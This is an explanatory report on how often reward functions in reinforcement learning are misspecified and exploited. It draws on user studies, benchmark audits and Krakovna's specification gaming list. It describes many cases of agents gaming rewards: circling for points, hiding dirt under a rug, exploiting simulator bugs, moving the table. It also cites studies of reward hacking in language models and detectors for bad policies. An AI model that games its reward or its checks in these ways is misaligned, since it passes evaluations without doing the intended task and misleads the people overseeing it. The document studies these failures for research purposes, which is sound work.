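Outside driving, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) includes a small check of rewards that come with standard robot tasks. Two of the researchers watched videos of trained agents and rated whether each did the task and whether it did so naturally. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, 9 of 67 agents earned more than 75% of the reference reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural and described agents that flailed wildly when they were supposed to walk or crawl.

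The researchers then wrote two simple programs by hand. One hopped while facing backwards, and the other rocked in place. Both received about as much reward as the trained agents, so the reward itself was flawed, and the agents' behavior was not just a quirk of training. On another set of tasks, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, about the weight of 300 kg.

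The nine out of nine figure is a share of high-scoring agents, not of reward functions, so it isn't directly comparable with the driving figures. The agents had also trained on rewards written by language models, and the benchmark's own reward was used only to grade them or to choose between drafts. The correlation between scores and people's ratings of whether the task was done was 0.78 on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, but only 0.26 on HumanoidBench. A failure rate from one group of tasks would therefore be a poor guide to the rate in another.

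The preference-order check has since become a graded measure. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient takes a set of attempts at a task, compares every pair, and calculates

(pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) / all pairs.

A perfect reward scores 1. A reward that puts a safe arrival first but prefers the crash to the parked car gets two of the three pairs right, so it scores (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, applied the measure to 500 attempts at each of three tasks: setting pandemic rules, giving insulin and driving on a highway. They found that a language model often wrote a poorly aligned reward even when they gave it a very detailed description of the true one. They could calculate the score because they had a true reward to compare with, which the driving papers did not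 have.

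## How often do experienced users write a wrong reward function under observation?

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people who knew reinforcement learning spend an hour designing a reward for a simple game. Sixteen of them (53%) submitted a misspecified reward, meaning that the behaviour that scored best was wrong in at least one version of the game. Watching people write rewards shows how they arrive at them, whereas an audit of published papers covers only the rewards that designers chose to keep. The team also surveyed 24 other practitioners about their latest reward function. The paper appeared in February 2023, so it describes working habits from roughly the end of the period.

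### What practitioners reported about their latest reward

For the survey, Booth and colleagues recruited people from the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies and two American research universities. They accepted only people who had designed a reward function in the past year, which left out researchers who only run ready-made benchmarks. Half of the 24 respondents had most recently worked on a robotics task and a third on a gridworld, a simple game on a grid of squares.

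Twenty-two respondents (92%) had refined their latest reward function by trial and error, and 15 had shaped it. Fifteen had relied on intuition when writing the first draft, and 15 had used someone else's reward function (respondents could choose several answers). Eighteen judged a reward function by watching the trained agent.

The last question asked whether the agent had behaved suboptimally after training:

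| Answer | People | Share of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exploited a loophole, so I changed the reward | 7 | 29% |
| Performance levelled off too low, so I changed the reward | 13 | 54% |
| Performance levelled off too low, so I changed the algorithm or settings | 11 | 46% |
| No suboptimal behaviour | 4 | 17% |

The 29% is the closest figure we have to an exploit rate per project from around this time. Even if the 24 were a random sample, the true share could be from about 15% to 49%. The 29% could also be an undercount, because the answer applied only to people who had noticed a loophole and then changed the reward.

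These answers partly support Irpan's ranking of failures. Between 13 and 20 people saw performance level off too low, so this problem affected two to three times as many projects as exploits. The phrase "the exception" suggests a much larger gap, though the survey counted projects, not runs.

More recent interviews suggest that people who design rewards still worry about exploits. Epoch AI, a research organisation, interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training tasks for those labs, and lists reward hacking as a top concern. The interviews do not give a rate either, and they concern the training of language models.

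### The Hungry Thirsty game

The 30 observed participants worked on a gridworld called Hungry Thirsty. The agent has 200 steps on a small grid, with food in one corner, water in another and walls in between. At each step it can move one square, eat or drink. Eating relieves hunger for one step, and works only if the agent is at the food and not thirsty. Drinking at the water removes thirst, which then returns with a probability of 10% at each step. The agent's score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. A good agent therefore drinks, walks to the food, eats until it becomes thirsty and walks back to the water.

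The designer chooses four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The game scores 1 point whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, and this score is a correct reward. Participants knew how the game was scored, and all the available algorithms could learn from this reward.

The participants came from four American research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were master's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. Booth and colleagues call them experts, but participants could qualify by passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth.

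Each participant chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, then trained at least three agents while thinking aloud. They could watch an agent play and see graphs of its true score, its return under their own reward and the squares where it spent its time. After 55 minutes they submitted their best combination. They received $40, plus $10 if the agent trained from their submission was among the ten best.

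### How the team tested the rewards

Booth and colleagues did not judge a reward by training an agent on it, because a failure could then have been due to the algorithm or an unlucky seed. They used *value iteration*, which calculates the best behaviour from the rules of the game. It begins with a guess V(s) at how much discounted reward the agent can still collect from each situation s. It then repeatedly replaces every guess with

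V(s) = max over actions of the expected value of [r + γV(s′)],

where r is the next reward and s′ the situation that follows. When the guesses have almost stopped changing, the best action in each situation is the one that achieves the maximum.

The team trained one policy with the plain reward and another with the participant's reward and discount factor. They then ran both policies for 100 episodes. If the participant's policy kept the agent fed for as many steps as the other policy, they called the participant's reward valid for that layout.

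There are 12 ways to put food and water in different corners, and the hardest arrangements put them in opposite corners. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6×6 grid, so the team gave the other 18 a 4×4 grid.

| Grid | Participants | Valid with adjacent corners | Valid with opposite corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4×4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

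The failure rate in the hardest layout was 67% on the large grid and 44% on the small one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The combined rate was 53%, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 70%.

Participants were asked to write a reward that works in every layout, and the failure rate by that standard was 53%. But only 17% of the rewards were wrong in the easier layouts. Some participants may never have seen their reward fail, because the game picked a new layout at random for each agent and only four of the 12 layouts use opposite corners. Someone who trained three agents had a 30% chance of not getting any of those four.

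### Why sensible numbers gave the wrong behaviour

One participant, P25, explained their reward values by comparing the four states. P25 gave 1 to the best state, being neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 to the worst, being both. P25 thought avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, so being only hungry got 0.3 and being only thirsty got −0.35.

With these numbers, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. The agent is then always hungry but never thirsty, and earns 0.3 per step. Suppose instead that it walks n steps to the food, eats until thirst strikes, which takes about ten steps on average, and walks n steps back. If it doesn't become thirsty on the way to the food, its average reward per step is roughly

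(n × hungry only + 10 × neither + n × hungry and thirsty) / (2n + 10).

In the hardest layout of the small grid, n is 9. P25's agent would earn 2.7 points on the way out and 10 while eating, then lose 9 on the way back. That makes 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, less than half of what it earns by staying at the water. The real average is lower because the agent becomes thirsty during about 61% of nine-step walks and has to turn back.

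| | Plain reward | P25's reward | P23's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry only | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty only | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average per step for staying at the water | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average per step for a round trip, at best (n = 9) | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The reward from another participant, P23, shows why the layout matters. When the food is three steps from the water, the same formula gives about 0.71 per step for a round trip, compared with 0.5 for staying put. At nine steps the two are equal if no walks are interrupted, and interruptions make staying put better. Consistent with this, the team's test showed that the reward was valid for adjacent corners but not for opposite ones.

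Booth and colleagues concluded from the participants' comments that the main cause of invalid rewards was rating each state by itself. The agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so it may earn more from a mildly good state that it can stay in forever than from an excellent one that is far away. About 83% of participants said something that suggested they were rating states, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. Even a participant who understood the problem could make the mistake. P23 remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect points at the water instead of looking for food, but P23's own reward function gives 0.5 for that state.

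Rating states doesn't always produce a wrong reward, though. About 25 people rated states and only 16 rewards were invalid, so at least nine of them must have submitted a valid one.

### Unnecessary shaping and overfitted rewards

Nearly all the participants (97%) shaped their reward, although the unshaped one would have worked. They tried 4.1 rewards on average, and only two people used just one. About half pointed out a specific mistake in their reward at least once before editing it, such as a penalty that discouraged the agent from walking back to the water.

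Booth and colleagues suspected that this kind of editing fits a reward to one algorithm at the expense of others, which they call *overfitting*. They trained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms with fixed settings. They counted a submitted reward as overfitted if one of the participant's other rewards beat it by more than 20,000 points on at least one algorithm. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. In one case, agents trained with the same algorithm were fed for about 28 steps per episode under a discarded draft and about 0.2 under the submitted reward.

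The 68% depends on a lenient definition. A total of 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes is only four extra fed steps out of 200 in each episode. A typical participant had three discarded rewards, and a win by any of them on any of the three algorithms was enough. When the team compared averages across all three algorithms, the figure was 11 out of 24 (46%). They also left out the algorithm settings that participants had chosen. The result therefore shows that many people passed over a draft that would have worked better with other settings, but not that the reward they submitted was the best one for their own set-up.

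A separate experiment without participants gives stronger evidence that overfitting can happen. The team trained agents on 5,196 rewards using Q-learning, a simple algorithm, and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. When they changed γ from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.07, where 1 would mean an identical order). With one reward, agents were fed for about 6 steps per episode at the higher γ and about 47 at the lower one. A designer who tests with only one setting can easily reject a reward that would have worked with another.

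### How far does the 53% apply elsewhere?

The figure comes from one toy game, and some features of the sessions probably made it higher than it would be in ordinary work. Most participants were students, and they had just read a page of instructions. An engineer can spend weeks on a reward and would usually know the task better. The bonus depended on how well the agent performed, which gave participants a reason to care more about training than about validity. A reward that trained quickly in most layouts could have been a sensible choice even if the policy that maximized it was wrong in the hardest one. Some failures may also be due to the participant's discount factor rather than the four reward values, because the test used both.

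Other features made the task unusually easy. Participants had only four numbers to choose, could see the true score, and were given a correct reward in the game's description. In most real tasks, nobody can write down the true score so simply. More time and experience may not make up for this difficulty, since seven of the nine published driving rewards gave a crash a higher score than a parked car.

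The 53% is also a share of reward functions, not training runs, and a learning agent might never discover that it can gain by staying at the water.

### Do people do better with a tool for checking rewards?

Booth and Knox later helped test the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the measure of how often a reward ranks pairs of attempts correctly, in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025). Eleven practitioners received a ranking of 12 recorded attempts at Hungry Thirsty, then repeatedly chose which of two rewards fitted the ranking better. A choice was correct if agents trained on that reward achieved higher true scores than agents trained on the other.

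The practitioners chose correctly 65% of the time when they had only the recordings and the two rewards, compared with 50% for guessing. Six of the 11 did no better than chance, though three made no mistakes. When they saw the coefficient for each reward, they were right 93% of the time, and adding a chart of the differences between the rankings raised this to 95%. They also found the work less demanding.

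The rewards came from Booth's participants or were adapted from theirs, and many contained the same mistake as P25's. In one pair, the rewards were (−5, 0, −2.5, 5) and (−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5), in the order used in the table above. Agents trained on the first were fed for about 30 steps per episode, and agents trained on the second for about one. In all 12 pairs, the better reward gave the lower value for being hungry but not thirsty. A practitioner who knew not to reward the agent for staying hungry could have picked the better reward in every pair without the tool.

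Muslimani and colleagues deliberately included rewards that assign a value to each state separately, so the 65% does not measure how well people judge rewards in general. They also used the game's true score to rank the attempts. In most projects a person would have to do the ranking, and they did not count the time this takes.

Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, therefore asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander. In this standard task, the agent has to land a spacecraft on a pad. The practitioners saw 15 pairs of video clips with an expert's preferences, and could check after each change how their reward scored the clips. Six of them also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained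 agents on each finished reward and measured how often they touched down on the pad:

| Group | Success rate for each person's reward | Average | Average number of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the coefficient | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 99% | 20% | 50 |
| With the coefficient | 0%, 17%, 60%, 99%, 100%, 100% | 63% | 44 |

The task's standard reward produced a 100% success rate, so the algorithm could learn the task. Five of the 11 rewards never produced a landing on the pad, and three of those five had an obvious sign error. Two rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad, and the third rewarded it for crashing. But these practitioners could not train an agent while adjusting the weights, so they had no chance to see the resulting behavior and correct the sign.

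## When does a flawed reward function spoil the trained behaviour?

More than half of the people who designed a reward for Hungry Thirsty got it wrong, but only 29% of the surveyed practitioners reported an exploit in their latest project. Both figures can be right because adding points for the wrong thing doesn't always change which behaviour scores best, and even when it does, the agent may never discover the new best-scoring behaviour.

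### Bonuses that cancel

Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward when the agent moves from state s to state s′. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that this does not change which policies are optimal.

With γ = 1, the bonus is simply the change in potential. Suppose an agent can walk round a loop of three places, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 3 and 6. It gains 3 points from A to B and 3 from B to C, then loses 6 on the way back to A. A full lap earns

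[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

The potential-based rewards around any loop sum to zero, because each potential is added once and subtracted once. If a designer rewards progress but omits the penalty for going back, the three steps of the loop give rewards of 3, 3 and 0, so the agent gains 6 points per lap for as long as it keeps walking.

In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) shows how added rewards can ruin a task. Four places lie in a row, with a goal to the right of the last one. Each step loses 1 point, except the final step into the goal, which gains 100, so walking straight there from the first place gains 97. If the designer adds 3 points for every step to the right, such a step gains 2, while a step to the left still loses 1. The agent can then gain 1 point each time it steps right and back, and can repeat this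 indefinitely. Suppose the designer instead gives the four places potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, gives the goal a potential of 9, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step. A step to the right between places still gains 2, but a step to the left loses 4. Going right and back therefore loses 2 points, as it did without the added rewards, and every route from the first place to the goal gains the same 9 extra points.

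The theorem also holds when γ is below 1. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies are preserved too, which matters in practice because a deep learning agent seldom finds the optimal policy.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for Q-learning, potential-based hints have the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of what each action will earn. The hints change where learning starts but not what the agent should end up doing. A badly chosen potential can still make learning very slow, so a run with these hints can fail even if the agent never exploits the reward.

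Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus not based on a potential may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Such a bonus does damage in some environments and none in others, so one can't count spoiled agents by counting these bonuses. The theorem also covers only the added bonuses, so if the original reward is wrong, potential-based shaping preserves the wrong best policy.

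### A bicycle and a city

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. They report, in a passage that Klassen quotes, that it "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point". The agent earned points on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost none on the rest. Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the task, so this was another exploit that designers found and removed while drafting the reward function.

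The agent needed some skill to exploit this reward. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a Danish article about the balancing stage, reports that agents fell about 500 times on average before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds. In one training run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres, too short to complete a circle with a radius of 20 metres, which is about 126 metres round. If the researchers had stopped training then, they would have seen a bicycle that fell over and had no reason to suspect the bonus for progress.

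Other designers closed such loopholes in advance. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), an agent that moves between street panoramas earns early rewards once it is within 200 metres of its goal. At 150 metres, for example, it earns half as much as it would for arriving. The designers gave these rewards only once per panorama and only when the agent was getting closer, so that it could not keep collecting them by moving around near the goal. The reward remained imperfect because the agent could still earn slightly more by taking a longer route. An agent that exploited this would still reach its goal, unlike the one on the bicycle.

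### Nine flawed rewards and stronger learners

Pan and colleagues tested whether stronger agents exploit reward flaws that weaker ones miss. They used four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in a pandemic, playing the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. For each task they chose a true reward and wrote one or more flawed proxies, nine in all. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some used a different measure of the same goal, and one measured only part of the road. They trained agents on the proxies and scored them by the true rewards.

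They measured an agent's strength mainly by the size of its neural networks, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did larger networks do worse on the true reward? | Abrupt shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
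| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell as the network grew for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell abruptly when the network passed a certain size and the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

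The clearest case of a flawed reward spoiling the trained behaviour is a car that has to join a busy highway. The true reward depended on commuting time, but the proxy rewarded the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp. In an invented example, 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all 21 slow to 23 metres per second, the average is 23. If it stops and the others continue at 25, the average is 20 × 25/21, or 23.8. Stopping therefore earns a higher proxy reward, even though the car on the ramp never completes its commute.

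The team also varied the agents' strength in other ways. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic simulation, and more infection testing, which gave the agent better information, lowered it slightly in the pandemic simulation. In Riverraid, an agent whose proxy put too little weight on smooth movement improved on both rewards at first, then got worse on the true one as training continued. This proxy appears to be one of the four that did no harm with larger networks, so a count based on training time might have found six harmful proxies out of nine.

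Not everyone would call all five bad results exploits. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because their true reward was the patient's expected cost, based on $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Many doctors would prefer the larger network's treatment. In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The team judged the early restrictions politically unpopular, but imposing them is much less clearly an exploit than a boat circling for points.

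The table also omits an exploit in Riverraid. The proxy with a penalty for shooting counts as harmless because larger networks generally survived longer and scored more points. But some agents triggered a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, and earned a high reward for surviving without shooting.

The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, and the correlation was higher early in training than at the end. Checking whether the two rise together would therefore not have exposed most of these flaws.

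### Which flaws do weak learners miss?

These results suggest that many flaws in rewards written before 2022 went unnoticed because the agents were too weak to exploit them. Designers often drafted rewards using small networks and short training runs, and when behaviour shifts abruptly at a threshold, there is no sign of the flaw below it. But Pan and colleagues used standard algorithms of the time, so other researchers could have crossed the same thresholds just by training a larger network.

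The proof that practically every imperfect proxy is hackable assumes that the agent can choose from a very large set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a companion result that if the set is finite, some imperfect proxies are safe within it under a mild condition. A learner that can reach only a few policies may therefore be safe with a reward that a stronger learner would exploit.

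Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a flawed reward harder lowers the true return. They generated thousands of small artificial environments, drew a true reward and a second reward at random, and mixed the two in different proportions to make proxies that ranged from very close to the true reward to almost unrelated to it. They then calculated policies that optimised each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell. In some of the other 80.7%, the true return could have levelled off well below what the correct reward would have achieved. The 19.3% figure is also not an estimate for real projects, because people don't write rewards by drawing numbers at random.

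Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping optimisation before the drop. A researcher who ran out of computer time may have got similar protection by accident, though often with an agent that couldn't do the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports no reward hacking in its runs of 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, but warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

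Even a weak learner can find a flaw in the reward if exploiting it is easier than doing the task. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a small network to clean a room of 25 squares. The reward came from a sensor that counted the squares without visible dirt. Throwing a rug over dirt took one action, while cleaning it up properly meant picking it up, carrying it to a bin and dropping it in. After 500 episodes, the agent covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin.

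In this task, a hand-written program that cleaned properly scored almost as well as one that only hid the dirt, averaging 23.9 points from the sensor against 24.0. The agent found the rug because random exploration leads there first. The potential-based hints Osei used to guide the agent could not help, because the flaw was in the sensor's reward. A penalty for hiding dirt, combined with demonstrations of honest cleaning, produced an agent that delivered two of the four patches. Osei tested a single layout, with a loophole built in on purpose.

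Another simple loophole appears in a miniature boat race on a 5×5 grid, where an agent can repeatedly collect 3 points by stepping on and off one tile. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that an agent with only 15,749 parameters discovers this loophole when trained on the proxy reward.

Neither gridworld paper compares weak and strong learners. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports that hacking mostly began between episodes 200 and 800, once agents were capable enough to discover exploits. Experts judged that 21.3% of 2,156 episodes contained hacking. These figures deserve little weight, because the researchers built three of their 15 environments to provoke hacking and counted some inefficient routes as hacking. The paper also describes 15,247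 episodes from 750 combinations of environment, algorithm and seed. That is about 20 episodes per combination, which is hard to reconcile with hacking that begins at episode 200.

Studies of language models give mixed evidence. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170% in four pairs of models. Language models are pretrained on a great deal of text about what people want, and more capable ones may infer the intended task better. An agent trained from scratch learns about the task only through the reward, so the SpecBench result may not apply to it.

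The main argument against there being many undiscovered flaws is that designers watched their agents and fixed the flaws they saw. This works best for flaws that are easy to exploit, because even a small network will exploit them in a short trial run. The flaws that survive to publication should therefore mostly be ones that only a stronger learner can exploit.

### From a flawed draft to a published exploit

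Two multiplications connect the rate of flawed rewards to the rate of published exploits:

P(run is exploited) = P(draft is flawed) × P(learner finds the flaw)

P(exploit is published) = P(run is exploited) × P(nobody notices)

The second factor on each line applies only to the cases that remain after the first. Suppose 53% of first drafts of reward functions are flawed, as in Hungry Thirsty, and one exploit in ten goes unnoticed.

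| Share of first-draft runs | If learners find 20% of flaws | If learners find 80% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reward | 47% | 47% |
| Flawed reward, no exploit | 42% | 11% |
| Flawed reward, exploited | 11% | 42% |
| Exploited and published unnoticed | 1% | 4% |

Only the 53% figure was measured, on a toy task, and the other inputs are guesses. Many runs without an exploit will also have failed to train as intended because they ended in a local optimum, which Irpan considered more common than exploits.

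Pan and colleagues provide a rough comparison for the guess about learners. They labelled 74 policies from networks of different sizes as acceptable or problematic. The problematic share ranged from 30% to 75% across five proxy rewards, which is within the assumed 20% to 80%. However, the team chose the flaws and the network sizes, and left out the ambiguous policies.

The table stops at the first draft, while real designers try again. Let e be the chance that a run is exploited and u the chance that nobody notices. If designers write a new draft each time they notice an exploit, and every draft carries the same risks, the share of published agents that exploit their reward is

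eu / (1 − e(1 − u)).

This gives 1% to 7%. On the same assumptions, between 24% and 48% of the published rewards would still be flawed. Flawed rewards can therefore be common while exploits are rare, as Knox and colleagues found in self-driving research. Their 19 papers are too few to narrow the range much.

The chance that nobody notices an exploit is the hardest input to guess, because it depends on the kind of exploit. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. On the pandemic task, their three detectors ranked a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one 45%, 60% and 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A person watching a bicycle go in circles would detect the problem much more reliably. Suppose 80% of exploits are that obvious and 1% of those escape notice, while half of the subtle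 ones do. About one in ten exploits would still escape notice overall, but more than nine in ten of the exploits that reach publication would be subtle.

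## How many runs that trained as intended do curated lists leave out?

Curated lists leave out every run that trained as intended, because people submit only exploits to them. Nobody knows how many such runs there were, but they must far outnumber the listed exploits. The best-known list has about 60 entries. One experiment from 2020 trained around 250,000 agents, and even if only one in 100 learned its task properly, that experiment would have produced 2,500 successes.

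Counting how many tasks in a fixed set anyone has ever exploited is more informative than dividing 60 by an enormous number of runs. So many of the runs repeat the same few tasks that dividing by them would not give a useful rate. A few benchmarks allow such a count of tasks, but it includes only exploits that people noticed and reported.

### How the best-known list grew

Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind published "Specification gaming examples in AI" in April 2018. Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database* preserves a March 2026 copy of the post. Krakovna merged several older lists into one spreadsheet, including Irpan's examples and the anecdotes from digital evolution, and added a form for anyone to submit more. Submissions must be examples of specification gaming, and Krakovna checks that they are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

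The rule excludes failures as well as successes. An agent that never learns anything or gets stuck in a local optimum does not qualify.

The list started with 30 examples. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues put the number at around 60. *Specification Gaming Examples*, an undated copy of the spreadsheet, also has about 60 entries, one of which cites a paper from 2021. The post was still inviting submissions in March 2026.

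This growth doesn't measure how often exploits happened, because contributors can submit old cases. The spreadsheet's entries go back to Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that collected points by falsely naming itself as the author of valuable items. About a third of the entries come from evolutionary search. The sources range from journal papers to a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner rewarded speed and penalised hits on the bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back.

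The entry for a game of hide-and-seek covers four exploits. According to its description, one of them, in which hiders ran away endlessly with a box, happened only "in rare cases". The entry would look the same whether all of 100 runs had ended this way or only one had and the other 99 had gone well.

The length of the list depends on three unknown quantities:

L = N × e × s,

where N is the number of runs, e is the share of runs that end in an exploit, and s is the share of exploits that reach the list. An exploit reaches it only if somebody notices it, describes it and submits it, and Krakovna accepts it. Suppose researchers trained a million agents. A list of 60 would fit an exploit rate of 0.06% if one exploit in ten reached it. It would fit a rate of 6% equally well if one in 1,000 did.

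### The boat race and its missing denominator

The most famous entry is the boat race, which OpenAI published in December 2016. The company had recently begun running experiments on Universe, its software for training and measuring agents. Most people would understand the aim of one of the games, Coast Runners, as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would still reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

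The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

Completing the course normally could not have earned as many points, so the fault was in the reward itself and the agent was not stuck in a local optimum.

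In their post, Clark and Amodei did not say how many games the benchmark contained, how many agents they trained or how the other games turned out. The rate of known exploits could be one in five or one in 50, depending on the number of racing games. The total number of games in Universe would not settle this, because the rate should count only games on which somebody trained an agent and looked at the result.

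### Counting tasks in standard benchmarks

Other collections of tasks have a known size. The table below counts each task once if the list contains an exploit of its usual reward, even if several agents exploited it.

| Collection | Tasks | Tasks with a listed exploit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's racing games | Not published | 1 (Coast Runners) | OpenAI |
| Standard set of Atari games | 57 | 4 (Q*bert, Montezuma's Revenge, Video Pinball, Road Runner) | *Specification Gaming Examples* |
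| MuJoCo robots in Gym, OpenAI's task library | About 10 | 1 (HalfCheetah) | *Specification Gaming Examples* |
| Fetch robot arm in Gym | 4 | 1 (FetchPush) | *Specification Gaming Examples* |
| Go, chess and shogi, scored by win or loss | 3 | 1 (Go) | *Specification Gaming Examples* |

The Q*bert exploits come from Chrabaszcz and colleagues, who tested an evolutionary algorithm on Atari games in 2018. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while avoiding enemies. One agent learned to bait an enemy into following it off a cliff, which earned enough points for an extra life, so the agent could repeat the trick forever. Another agent found a bug that, for reasons the researchers did not know, stopped the game from advancing to the second round. The platforms began to blink, and the agent gained close to a million points before its time ran out.

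Four of 57 Atari games is 7%, but people may disagree about which games to count. In Road Runner, the agent killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second, which some players might consider a good tactic. One of the two exploits in Montezuma's Revenge makes a key reappear, which may be an intended feature. In the other, an agent stays in a treasure room indefinitely and collects unlimited points. Video Pinball is a clearer case. The agent moved the ball near a high-scoring switch without using the flippers, then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch.

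The list also has Atari entries that don't belong in this count. Four of them, including one for Pong, involve rewards that a network learned from human judgements. Another is about Elevator Action, which is not one of the 57 games. In that game, the agent stayed on the first floor and killed the same enemy repeatedly for a small reward.

The robot and board-game rows involve too few tasks to support a percentage. The HalfCheetah agent caused a numerical overflow in the simulator while pursuing forward speed. The Fetch arm was supposed to slide a block to a target on a table but moved the table instead. In the Go case, one programmer's reimplementation of AlphaGo learned to pass forever when passing was allowed. This does not show that agents exploited the win-or-loss reward in AlphaGo itself.

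A count of tasks that anyone has ever exploited can also only rise as people train more agents. If an exploit occurs in one run in 10,000, a researcher who trains ten agents will almost certainly miss it. If the whole field trains 10,000 agents, there is a 63% chance that it occurs at least once. The 7% is therefore not the chance that an Atari run ends in an exploit.

### Why established benchmarks have fewer exploits

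Many people have already trained agents on a standard task's reward and had a chance to find its loopholes, whereas an engineer who writes a new reward is the first to train an agent on it.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a share f of new rewards is flawed, each user of a flawed reward has a chance q of discovering the flaw, and the field drops a task as soon as anyone does. After k users, the share of surviving tasks that are flawed is

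f(1 − q)^k / [f(1 − q)^k + 1 − f].

If f is 53%, the share of invalid rewards in the Hungry Thirsty experiment, and q is 30%, which is a guess, then 44% of the surviving rewards are flawed after one user and 3% after ten.

The choice of tasks helps too. Atari games come with a ready-made score. In chess or Go, winning is the goal itself, so the designer doesn't need a substitute such as distance travelled or targets hit.

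But earlier users can remove only the flaws that their agents could find. If q is zero because the agents are too weak, even ten users won't find the flaw. The treasure room in Montezuma's Revenge is the last room before the next level, so an agent must play well enough to reach it before it can discover the bug. Researchers found the bug in 2019 with Go-Explore, a method designed for games that are hard to explore.

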